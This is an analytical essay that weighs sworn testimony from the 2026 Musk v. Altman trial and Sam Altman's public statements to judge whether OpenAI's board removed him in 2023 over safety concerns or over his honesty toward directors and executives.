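The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Murati had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before his removal (Isaac, 2024). This surprised many people because she had been one of his leading public defenders. Her signature came first on the letter in which employees threatened to leave. On the Sunday after the removal, she texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this," apparently referring to the directors' statement defending their decision.

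Toner was bitter about it. She testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the removal, waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind." She also said that Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the removal.

Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller account of why they had dismissed him. She was afraid of the company "completely blowing up" and said it had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart." She may have collected evidence against Altman in the hope that someone would make him behave better, and her 2022 notes show that she had already asked him directly to change. But Sutskever testified at trial that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time," according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI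 exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). She must have had some idea that the screenshots might contribute to his removal.

Murati had a reason to describe her complaints as being about management and to play down safety, whether or not safety was a large part of them. Many executives think their boss is chaotic but would still rather keep him than watch the company collapse. If she had testified that Altman tried to get a model past a safety review and that this frightened her, she would have had to explain why she then led the campaign to give him his job back.

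Murati now has the opposite incentive, because she left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which would benefit if customers thought OpenAI careless. Yet she didn't use the deposition to call OpenAI careless. She answered a question about one false statement, then described the whole problem in terms that make OpenAI look badly run more than dangerous. Her restraint and the oath are both mild evidence that she was honest. Making up the GPT-4 Turbo story would also have been foolish, since Kwon, who still works for OpenAI, could contradict it.

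Murati gave her account again in June 2026 at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco, which The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) called her first major media appearance since she left OpenAI. According to a Chinese report of the event, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), she said that once she realized the decision might be catastrophic for the company, she felt she had to act quickly, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't. This explains why she helped bring Altman back, but not why the directors had removed him.

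### Sutskever's memo

Lawyers deposed Sutskever for most of a day on 1 October 2025, and he testified for about an hour at the trial on 11 May 2026. At the deposition, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo read him the accusation on the first page of Sutskever's memo, that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying," undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever agreed that this had clearly been his view, and when Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "termination."

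Sutskever told the independent directors what he thought before he wrote anything. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever also wrote a separate memo criticizing Brockman. Various lawyers have it, but Musk's side had not obtained it when the deposition ended.

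The section headings and episodes that came up in questioning nearly all concern how people were treated. One section, "Pitting People Against Each Other," includes a quarrel from before 2021, when Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting this. Another section accuses Altman of "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave him feedback. In a third episode, Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Only the section on GPT-4 Turbo concerns a safety process, and its heading refers to the lie to Murati rather than to any risk from the model.

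Sutskever told Eddy that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year." He didn't like the word "planning," because removing Altman hadn't been feasible for most of that time. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam," and several departures in 2023 created that majority. Reuters reported from the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, but in the deposition he said he collected the screenshots only after the directors asked.

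Sutskever's wish was at least a year old, so it dated from about the time of ChatGPT's launch, or earlier. The developer conference of November 2023 therefore can't have turned him against Altman, however angry the release of GPTs made him, and GPT-4 Turbo can't have been the original reason either. He may still have had a long-running disagreement with Altman about safety, but if so, he had a good chance to put it in the memo.

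### What he hadn't checked

Eddy spent much of her time asking Sutskever how he knew what he had written. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. He also hadn't spoken to Diane Yoon, whom the memo placed at meetings between Murati and Altman, or to Peter Welinder, whom it named as a witness. The memo suggested that the directors talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he didn't know whether anyone had. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

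Sutskever explained that he "fully believed" what Murati told him. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board, he said he had thought he knew at the time, but realized in hindsight that he had known only through other people. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." He did not retract the charge, and when Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

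This considerably weakens the memo as proof that Altman lied, but weakens it much less as evidence of why the directors acted. If Sutskever and the others believed in November 2023 that Altman had lied about a safety review, that belief could have contributed to his removal even if Kwon would have told them it was a misunderstanding.

### The question nobody seems to have asked

In the published excerpts of his deposition, no lawyer asked Sutskever whether he wanted Altman gone because of a safety concern, and the reports of his trial testimony don't mention the question either. Eddy came closest when she asked at the deposition whether he regarded Toner and McCauley as experts in AI safety. His lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected, the lawyers argued about relevance, and he never answered. Agnolucci later said the reasons for the removal "have been made clear," so Sutskever may have said more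 about them in other parts of the deposition.

Neither side had much to gain by asking. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to see Altman as a liar, and they already had that accusation in the memo's first sentence. A lawyer for OpenAI would be reluctant to ask the company's former chief scientist whether its chief executive could safely be trusted with powerful AI.

Sutskever came closest to explaining his own reasons in an answer he gave at the trial. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he said that he supported the firing because an environment in which executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal." This reason concerns how well an organization can function, and it would apply equally to a company with a goal unrelated to AI, such as curing malaria.

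Some employees took Sutskever's November 2023 remark about AGI that "benefits all of humanity" as a complaint about speed. They had some reason to, since The Information's *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* reports that staff had been arguing about safety before the removal. Read alongside the trial testimony, the remark has a plainer meaning. Sutskever thought OpenAI couldn't reach its goal of AGI that benefits humanity with a company full of misinformed executives, so the chief executive who misinformed them had to be removed.

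The two statements differ slightly, though, because "any grand goal" is only about whether OpenAI would succeed, while "benefits all of humanity" is also about whether its success would be good for people. Someone who feared an AGI under Altman's control could have made the earlier remark sincerely, but the later one, about "any grand goal", would have left out part of his thinking. Sutskever certainly cared about the danger. He had helped to lead the superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future models, and he told the jury that its work was the most important at OpenAI for the long term.

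He also said at the deposition that the person who ends up in control of AGI would, with very few exceptions, most likely be somebody "very good with the way of power," and that choosing among such people would be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get there. Someone with that view might see little point in replacing one such leader with another. But he called this his view "right now," so he may have been more hopeful in 2023.

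Other evidence makes Sutskever an unlikely leader of a faction that wanted to slow OpenAI down. In 2022 he complained in a text to Murati and others that the company was treating open-source AI as a side show and was "not going far enough to really hurt stability," meaning its rival Stability AI. In the exchange that Heath published, Murati was the one who objected to rushing out a model "at any cost" because a competitor might release one first. A year later, when Toner's paper praised Anthropic for its caution, Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to have written it. At one point he supported asking her to leave the board. He was also "very unhappy" about the idea of merging with Anthropic, which the directors discussed on the weekend after Altman's removal.

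This doesn't show that Sutskever thought Altman's pace was safe, since he could have wanted to beat a rival in 2022 and become more worried by 2023. But it would be surprising evidence to find if he had been part of the alleged conspiracy with Toner to slow OpenAI down.

### The reversal, and $7 billion

Sutskever withdrew his support for Altman's removal on Monday, 20 November. Asked why in his deposition, he answered, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." He told the jury he felt he had put his life into the company. He had badly misjudged its staff and had not expected them to "feel strongly either way" about losing Altman. He also said the process had been rushed, blamed the board's inexperience, and told the jury the board's legal advice "wasn't very good."

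Sutskever's reversal is weak evidence against the idea that he acted out of fear of catastrophe. If he had voted to remove Altman because he thought Altman might do terrible harm with AGI, it would be odd to save the company by putting him back in charge. He might more easily have decided to tolerate dishonesty toward executives. But Altman was on his way to Microsoft, so a director who feared catastrophe could also have decided to bring him back.

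Money may also have been a factor. Sutskever had about $4 billion in vested shares at the time of the removal, though he testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing them. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) reported that his stake was worth roughly $7 billion by the trial. Musk's lawyers expected him to favor the other side and asked the judge to treat him as a hostile witness, which would have let them ask leading questions. She refused but gave the lawyers for both Musk and OpenAI extra leeway.

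He also thought OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers, but he wasn't sure. He had seen no bills, and he said he didn't "know who else it would be." He testified that nobody at the company had told him to hire them and that he had not discussed the lawsuit with anyone there.

With that much at stake, Sutskever had good reason not to say that OpenAI's chief executive was dangerous. He could not deny having called Altman a liar, because Molo had the memo, but he could answer the questions he got and volunteer nothing about safety without risking perjury. He also had a reason to bring safety up. In 2024 he founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, and a story about having tried to stop a reckless rival would have been excellent advertising for it. He told Molo only that the company was for doing "a new and different kind of research."

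The memo deserves more weight than the testimony because Sutskever wrote it before there was a lawsuit or a rival company, for three directors, and sent it in a form meant to disappear. He wanted them to dismiss Altman, and their duty was to ensure that AGI benefited humanity. If he had believed that Altman was rushing to release dangerous systems, that would have been his strongest argument, but he opened with the charge that Altman lied. He might have made the safety argument aloud, since he had been talking to the directors for some time and they had asked him specifically for screenshots, which are better evidence of contradictions than of recklessness. Even so, if speed or risk was his main complaint, it is hard to explain why he didn't open with it.

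## The testimony of the directors who voted for the removal

Toner and McCauley, two of the three directors who received Sutskever's memo, have since explained their votes under oath. Lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* questioned both on video in 2025. The jury watched excerpts of Toner's testimony on 6 and 7 May 2026, then excerpts of McCauley's on 7 May. Neither witness was in the courtroom, so nobody could ask them about what other witnesses had said since they were questioned.

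### A "pattern of behavior"

Toner testified that the removal began when Sutskever asked to talk to her and told her he had serious concerns about Altman. According to Robertson and colleagues, who covered the trial live, she blamed a "pattern of behavior" rather than any one action. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* gives a fuller version of the former directors' testimony, in which the pattern concerned Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight" and included the complaints from Sutskever and Murati.

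Toner had said most of this before, in her resignation post, her joint statement with McCauley and the 2024 podcast. But no report of her testimony has her repeating the statement that the Wall Street Journal attributed to her in December 2023, that safety wasn't the reason for the firing. The lawyers may not have asked, but her broadest denial still rests on a reporter's paraphrase.

She said that learning of ChatGPT's release from Twitter hadn't surprised her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things." She took it as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role." In the reported testimony, she didn't complain that ChatGPT was dangerous.

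Toner also had a low opinion of the safety reviews that Altman allegedly misreported. She compared making AI models to alchemy, because nobody has a clear-cut way to test whether they are safe, and said the deployment safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the reviews were that rough, a model that skipped one wasn't necessarily more dangerous than a model that passed. Her objection makes more sense as a complaint about whether the company followed its own rules and told the board the truth. A director who distrusts the tests could also have more reason to fear the models, but nobody reports Toner saying so.

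ChatGPT had been out for nearly a year when the directors removed Altman, and they had known almost from the start that he hadn't warned them about its release. They had left him in place, so that episode wasn't enough by itself. The change came in the autumn of 2023, when two of his most senior executives told the directors they couldn't trust him either. The older incidents could still have mattered, because the executives' stories would have been easier to dismiss if the directors had never caught Altman misleading them.

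### Six questions for McCauley

McCauley joined the board in November 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a structure that she thought could resist pressure from investors. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her video testimony that the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries of senior leaders. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) takes its headline from her account that the directors were also hearing that other people at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty.

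None of McCauley's three buckets is safety. Safety comes up when a lawyer asks her about particular incidents, in an exchange that Heath published. The table lists the six incidents with her answers and pairs each incident with the same kind of complaint about money.

| What the lawyer asked about | McCauley's answer | The same complaint about money |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's "foot-dragging" over adding an AI safety expert to the board | The failure to add one "exacerbated our concerns, yes" | He stalls the appointment of a director who can read accounts |
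| His claim that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | "Yes, that was a factor" | He says the auditors approved three sets of accounts when they approved one |
| His failure to disclose a GPT-4 test in India that had no safety board review | "Yes" | He doesn't mention that a partner spent joint funds without approval |
| His failure to inform the board before ChatGPT's release | "Yes" | He doesn't mention a large acquisition until it is done |
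| His false claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board | "Yes" | The complaint stays the same, because it is about a director |
| His claim that the legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review | "Yes," and the directors "saw screenshots to that effect" | He says the legal department excused a payment from audit |

Heath doesn't name the lawyer, but it was almost certainly one of Musk's, since every question helps Musk's case. The questions were leading, so McCauley only had to agree, and three times she just said "Yes." Words such as "foot-dragging" and "misrepresentation" are therefore the lawyer's. The lawyer referred to "those incidents," so McCauley may have brought up some of them herself earlier in the deposition, but the published exchange doesn't include that part.

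McCauley was answering leading questions, so her answers are better evidence of what happened than of what she thought mattered most. She was under oath and could have said no. When the lawyer blamed Altman's foot-dragging in a question about the safety expert, she resisted a little, describing a process that was "unable to result in" new members. Her willingness to qualify that answer gives more weight to her plain agreement with the other questions.

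### If the subject had been money

Four of the six incidents involve a safety process or the oversight of safety: the search for an expert, the three enhancements, the test in India, and GPT-4 Turbo. Comparing them with similar conduct over money helps to separate what was wrong with Altman's alleged conduct from its subject. If a complaint would be just as valid about financial accounts as about safety reviews, a director could make it without any view about AI risk.

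The complaint about the three enhancements easily passes this test. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman said in the winter of 2022 that all three had been approved, and Toner later learned that only one had. Any board would object to a chief executive who invented two approvals, whether from auditors or safety reviewers. The GPT-4 Turbo complaint is similar, though it depends on Murati's account of what Altman told her.

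Microsoft ran the test in India without the joint safety board's approval, according to the same account, and Altman didn't tell the directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment itself as one of the red flags that led to the removal. The lawyer asked McCauley only about Altman's failure to disclose it. That failure would be just as objectionable if the undisclosed matter were financial. The skipped review is a safety matter, but Microsoft is at least partly to blame for it.

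Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when OpenAI released ChatGPT, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about a launch without "any semblance of board communication." Like Toner, she was objecting that nobody had told the board, an objection directors could also raise about an acquisition.

According to Robertson and colleagues, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, and that director said she never had. McCauley is the best witness to this incident because she knows what she said. Altman's reported offer to apologize for misrepresenting some directors' views makes the charge against him hard to dismiss. The false claim was not about safety, although the quarrel behind it began with Toner's paper on how AI companies signal caution.

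The dispute over adding a **safety expert** to the board comes closer to a safety disagreement than anything else on the list. The board had considered four researchers known for their work on the dangers of AI: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed in her deposition that Altman dragged his feet, and said he "contributed to us significantly being deadlocked." He generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background" instead. Nobody accuses him of saying anything false or hiding anything in this incident. He and the outside directors wanted different kinds of people to oversee OpenAI.

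But the deadlock could equally have been a fight over votes. Employees and outsiders were evenly split on the board, so one new member could decide any dispute. Altman might have objected to any candidate likely to side with Toner, whether a safety researcher or an accountant. The outsiders had the same reason to want an ally. McCauley's and Toner's answers don't show how much of the deadlock was about expertise and how much was about control.

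All six complaints would still make sense if they were about money, and only the one about the safety expert would lose much of its substance. A director could agree with all six and still sincerely say that the removal wasn't about safety.

Safety may still have been more than incidental to the firing. Money is about the most serious thing a chief executive can mislead an ordinary company's directors about. If they fired him for inventing an auditor's approval, they could truthfully say that the company was solvent and that they had never disagreed with him over how much to borrow, but they couldn't credibly say that his dismissal had nothing to do with the company's finances. For OpenAI's board, a safety review serves the same purpose as an audit. If McCauley's answers are true, "not about safety" can mean that no model was dangerous and that nobody was arguing about risk or speed, but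 not that safety processes played no part.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofits, made a similar argument to the jury. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board couldn't accept that even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety is core to OpenAI's mission. He was charging $1,500 an hour for his work. He also took Molo's facts as given, and Murati says the model was reviewed. But his reasoning is sound without those facts and would also apply to the three enhancements.

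### The money complaints

The directors also had complaints about money, which the lawyer's list omits. Toner testified that D'Angelo was at a dinner where other investors and founders asked him about conflicts of interest in the OpenAI Startup Fund. D'Angelo emailed the board to ask how the fund worked, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it. Altman said he didn't benefit from the $175 million fund. The directors were troubled that he hadn't told them he owned it, because he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

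Altman also suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to rejoin the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it seemed very inappropriate, and he didn't go ahead. Toner called the idea a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence."

These episodes help test the comparison because they show that the directors did object when Altman didn't tell them about a financial interest or proposed a payment that would compromise a colleague. One reporter in the courtroom described Toner as testifying that the removal was "primarily" about the fund. Toner herself said that no single action led to the removal, so the ranking is probably the reporter's, though the fund was clearly not a minor issue.

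The count of four safety-related incidents out of six therefore reflects what one lawyer chose to ask about. Adding the fund, the Hurd donation, and an attempt to remove D'Angelo from the board, which Toner also described, makes it four out of nine. Musk's lawyers may have asked McCauley about the fund in another part of her deposition, since it would have supported their accusation that OpenAI's leaders were enriching themselves. Either way, a count of incidents can't show how much each one mattered to the people voting.

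### What each side wanted from the witnesses

Musk needed the jury to believe that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable mission. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. A chief executive who got models past safety reviews and hid it from his directors fitted that story. If the directors had fired Altman for that reason, Musk could present them as the last defenders of the mission and their defeat as the moment OpenAI gave it up.

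OpenAI benefited if the removal looked like a management quarrel mishandled by an inexperienced board, since that would have no bearing on whether the company had kept its promises to its donors. KTVU noted that OpenAI was also moving toward selling shares to the public. The company would not have wanted investors to hear that its directors had doubted its safety reviews. When Musk's side called Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on AI safety, OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

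In Toner's deposition, a questioner, presumably a lawyer for OpenAI, went through how the directors had reached their decision. They had not let Altman or Brockman give his side, pulled either man's personnel file, or asked for input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer. Toner was at times visibly annoyed. She was also asked about merger talks with Anthropic, in which the directors discussed making its head, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI. She said she had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options."

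Toner's answers support the charge of inexperience, which Sutskever also made, but are weak evidence of motive. The directors may have hurried because they feared an imminent release, but fear that Altman would find out and stop them explains their haste at least as well, and Sutskever gave that fear as his reason for secrecy. Press accounts of McCauley's video mention no comparable questions, so her six answers have been tested less in public than Toner's account.

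Judge Gonzalez Rogers also affected what the jury heard. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about AI's dangers. A lawyer could safely ask whether Altman had told the truth about a review, but asking whether the model was dangerous would have been risky. It is therefore somewhat less telling that neither woman accused Altman of recklessness in the reported excerpts.

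The absence of such an accusation is still telling, because Musk's lawyers had every reason to find and play one if the depositions contained it. They had hours of video from Toner and McCauley, whom much of the industry suspected of firing Altman to slow AI down. Both women agreed that he had misled the board, partly about safety processes. This fits Toner's 2023 denial that she wanted to slow the company down, and suggests that McCauley did not want to either.

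McCauley went further than Toner in one respect. She testified that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit company at a time when "the stakes" were "going to get a lot higher." The Mendocino Voice adds in brackets that she meant the stakes for AI safety, and it is hard to see what else she could have meant. This is the best sworn evidence that at least one of the four directors feared powerful AI under a chief executive whom nobody could check. She could have had that fear without thinking any existing model was harmful, if she expected much more capable ones and doubted that the board would hear the truth about them.

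### Adam D'Angelo

D'Angelo seems never to have explained his vote in public, in testimony or in an interview. *OpenAI’s board needs to say something* (The Verge, 29 November 2023) complained that the directors' silence was "growing quite loud." Heath's list of the main depositions unsealed in January 2026 includes the other three directors who voted for the removal, but not D'Angelo.

Most of what is known about his thinking comes from Toner. She testified that he became a more engaged director after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022, "because the technology seemed to be advancing." That could reflect a growing worry about powerful AI, or simply a sense that the job had become more important. She described him doing something in only two episodes, the Startup Fund and the Hurd donation, and in both he was concerned with conflicts of interest.

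In April 2023 Altman had also emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo should probably step down, because Quora's product Poe gave users access to chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI's competitors. Toner was surprised, because the directors had already agreed that a conflict was excessive only if somebody was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora wasn't doing. When she pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

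Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about the problem. Toner later learned that Altman had never tried to solve it and had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively.

Brockman confirmed at the trial that he had supported removing D'Angelo, or at least having him sit out some decisions. According to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, he explained that Quora had launched a chatbot in February 2023 that competed with ChatGPT. That is a reasonable objection to a director, even if Brockman had other motives. D'Angelo could therefore have had a business motive or a personal grievance when he voted to fire Altman, though no evidence has emerged that he acted on either.

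D'Angelo was the director who looked for a settlement during the crisis. In texts with Murati that became trial exhibits, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration," according to The Verge (2026). Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work. Since D'Angelo was negotiating over who would sit on the new board, he evidently cared what checks Altman would face if he returned. A director worried about either honesty or AGI would care about that.

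The gap in the record matters because the removal needed all four votes, including D'Angelo's. If he voted out of concern about speed or risk, Toner's denial on behalf of all four directors was wrong about him.

D'Angelo would now be an awkward witness because he still sits on OpenAI's board, chaired by Bret Taylor, and has duties of confidentiality and every reason to protect the company. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman. As best she could remember, D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor as a possible director before the removal, and Taylor had himself raised his many connections to Altman. If D'Angelo said today that safety had played no part in his vote, the statement would serve OpenAI's interests and count for little, whereas an admission that it had played a part would go against those interests and be among the strongest evidence anyone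 could offer.

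## Sam Altman's own accounts

Altman has discussed his removal in interviews, an essay, a blog post and sworn testimony, but he doesn't seem to have said in any of them that safety was not the reason. He has blamed misunderstandings, poor governance and his own fights with directors. In January 2025 he suggested that the directors had acted partly out of fear that AGI would go wrong. Lightcap, Shear and Toner, by contrast, each ruled out some kind of safety motive.

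### Declining to explain

Days after he got his job back, Altman gave an interview alongside Murati. He repeatedly declined to say why the board had fired him, but said he "very much" welcomed the independent investigation the new board had promised, according to Western Balkans University's repost of the interview, *Sam Altman seems to admit the existence of “new secret AI project*. Stanton's *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions* focused entirely on his non-answers. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Altman called the day of the firing "wild" and said it had caught him "off guard," but he no longer wanted to talk about it, according to Pringle's *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (2024).

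Altman had a good reason not to give the press his account in the winter after his firing. WilmerHale was interviewing his employees, and they would have known which version of events their chief executive preferred. Staying quiet was also safer for him, because the review might have contradicted what he said.

When OpenAI published the summary of the review in March 2024, Altman apologized for how he had handled a conflict with a former director. That September he said on a podcast that the firing was "this crazy traumatic thing to go through," according to Shibu in Entrepreneur. Neither statement explains what the four directors were thinking.

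### Two kinds of "governance failure"

Another podcast host asked Altman in 2024 whether he trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first. Altman answered that a company like his needed robust governance. He added that the board had been legally able to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work," which he called "its own kind of governance failure." Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, played the clip to the jury two years later. OpenAI's lawyer then had Altman clarify that the old board did technically fire him, rehire him and appoint its own successors.

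Altman (2025) used the phrase again in *Reflections*, a January 2025 essay, where he described the whole event as "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included." On the podcast he had meant that the directors couldn't make their decision last, but in the essay he counted the decision itself as part of the failure. He wrote that they had fired him by surprise on a video call and published a blog post right after hanging up. He also wrote that he wished he had done things differently, but didn't say what.

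"Governance failure" describes how people made and reversed a decision. It fits both a board that panicked about AGI and one that caught its chief executive lying, so it doesn't identify the cause. The essay's only direct comment on the cause is that none of those involved could get "satisfactory answers about what had happened, or why."

### The interview that points toward safety

In an interview with Bloomberg that same month, Altman said the old directors had sincerely believed in what they were doing and had a real "concern about AGI going wrong," according to Quartz. He thought they may also have believed that "AGI was right around the corner and we weren't being responsible with it." He said he could respect that while totally disagreeing with the details of everything else.

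If Altman was right that the directors thought the company was being irresponsible with a technology that was nearly here, then they disagreed with him about how much risk to accept, which is a safety disagreement. Shear, however, had called the directors' reasoning "completely different" from that, and Toner had denied that they wanted to slow the company down.

But Altman was guessing. He said "maybe," and his evidence for the directors' conviction was Toner's remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. *OpenAI #10*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this part of the interview, in which Altman called the remark what "courage of convictions actually looks like." Toner made the remark after the vote, so it is weak evidence of why any director voted to fire him. A month after the interview, she was still denying that the firing had been about safety versus progress, and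 she knows her own reasons for voting, which Altman has to infer.

The theory also helped Altman. If the directors had fired him out of sincere fear of AGI, he could look generous by forgiving them, and people would pay less attention to whether he had lied to them. He may still have believed the theory, perhaps because he remembered Murati's text from that weekend, in which she told him that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi."

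The interviewer also asked what the board had meant by "consistently candid." Altman said there had been "an unfair characterization of a number of things," including how he had told the directors about ChatGPT's launch, which he said he remembered differently. He conceded having "issues with various board members" over what he saw as conflicts of interest or other bad behavior, and he said they had disliked how he tried to remove them.

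That admission is better evidence than his theory about AGI, because it concerns his own conduct and doesn't flatter him. It supports Toner's account that Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo as well as her. The blogger thezvi thinks these attempts were the primary cause of Altman's firing, and that he probably lied to directors about one another to win a majority. Altman didn't admit to lying, but he did admit that the directors resented his methods, which is a reason for firing him unrelated to how dangerous the models were.

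Altman denied having been "sneaky." He conceded only that because OpenAI was moving so fast, "the board did not understand the full picture." This is close to the directors' complaint that he kept them from supervising the company. He agreed that they lacked the information they needed to supervise it, but attributed this to the company's speed. If a model went to customers in India without a safety review and the directors didn't hear about it, both his statement and theirs would describe that accurately.

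Altman wrote about his firing again in an April 2026 blog post, a day after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. Kotova's *The ring of power pushes insanity* recounts that the post was also a reply to the New Yorker investigation in which former colleagues described him as a liar. AIChief's *Sam Altman hits back at incendiary New Yorker amid home attack* reports that he was not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board." He also said that his habit of "being conflict-averse" had caused great pain for him and for OpenAI.

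Somebody who dislikes conflict may tell each colleague what they want to hear, which is almost exactly what Murati complained about. Altman didn't draw that connection himself, and in the post, as reported, he didn't say what the conflict was about.

### On the witness stand

Altman also gave a deposition in 2025. Parts of it became public in January 2026 (techyes.pages.dev, 2026), but the press does not seem to have reported any explanation he gave in it for his removal. His main sworn account is therefore his testimony of 12 May 2026, which lasted about four hours.

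Luciano-Adams quotes Altman telling the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He said he had not been trying to do "anything other than make safe AI and distribute it to humanity," and that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings." He called his removal an "incredible betrayal." The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and insisted that it was all miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

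Altman's answer need not be a denial about safety. Molo was pressing him about lying, so he was contrasting a misunderstanding with a lie, not listing every cause he would exclude. Attributing the removal entirely to miscommunication and lost trust would leave no role for safety, but the word "all" is the reporter's, since the account doesn't quote Altman directly. Altman's phrase "make safe AI" described his own aim. The directors could have believed him and still thought him reckless, or untruthful about safety reviews.

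Altman denied intending to deceive, which leaves open whether he told the board things that were false. For example, he could have misread an email about the three GPT-4 enhancements, in which case both his testimony and McCauley's would be true. Honest mistakes become harder to believe in as the incidents accumulate, and the directors always said they were complaining about a pattern. But Altman must have told the board thousands of things over the years, and the people who wanted him gone chose the examples.

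The main reports of Altman's testimony include no answer to the accusations about safety reviews. Molo had made the release of GPT-4 Turbo part of his case when he questioned his nonprofit expert, so he may well have asked Altman about it, and the reporters may have left it out. Altman's general denial doesn't quite cover that episode, because he denied trying to deceive the board, while Murati accused him of telling her something false about the legal department's view.

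Molo read Altman a list of the witnesses who had said under oath that he lied, misled or deceived: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. That would be odd, since newspapers had covered the testimony for a week and Toner had been making the accusation in public for two years. According to a CNN report carried in ABC7's live updates, he said he was unaware only of "some specific accusations," which is more plausible.

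The rest of the cross-examination was about his character.

- Molo opened by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said "I believe so," then changed it to a plain yes, according to Quartz (2026).
- Asked whether he always told the truth, he said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," as Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, reported for NPR.
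- To the question of whether he had misled people in business, he answered "I do not think so," according to DW.
- He denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying," as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

Altman would have given roughly these answers whether or not he was being honest, so they are little help in explaining why the board acted. An exchange about money is a little more informative. Altman had told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Molo pointed out that he held an indirect interest, and Altman acknowledged one through the startup incubator Y Combinator. His Senate answer may have been defensible if "equity" meant shares in his own name, but it gave senators an incomplete picture. That is a good reason to read "I was not trying to deceive the board" as claiming only what it literally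 says.

Altman's lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations," according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. The judge had also stopped Molo when he tried to bring up the New Yorker article. But the four witnesses on Molo's list had testified under oath, and two of them had voted to fire Altman after hearing from the other two.

### What he was in a position to know

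Altman testified that his removal surprised him and that the board gave little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming. This is easy to believe because Sutskever had deliberately kept the 52-page memo from him, and the public announcement gave no example of such behavior.

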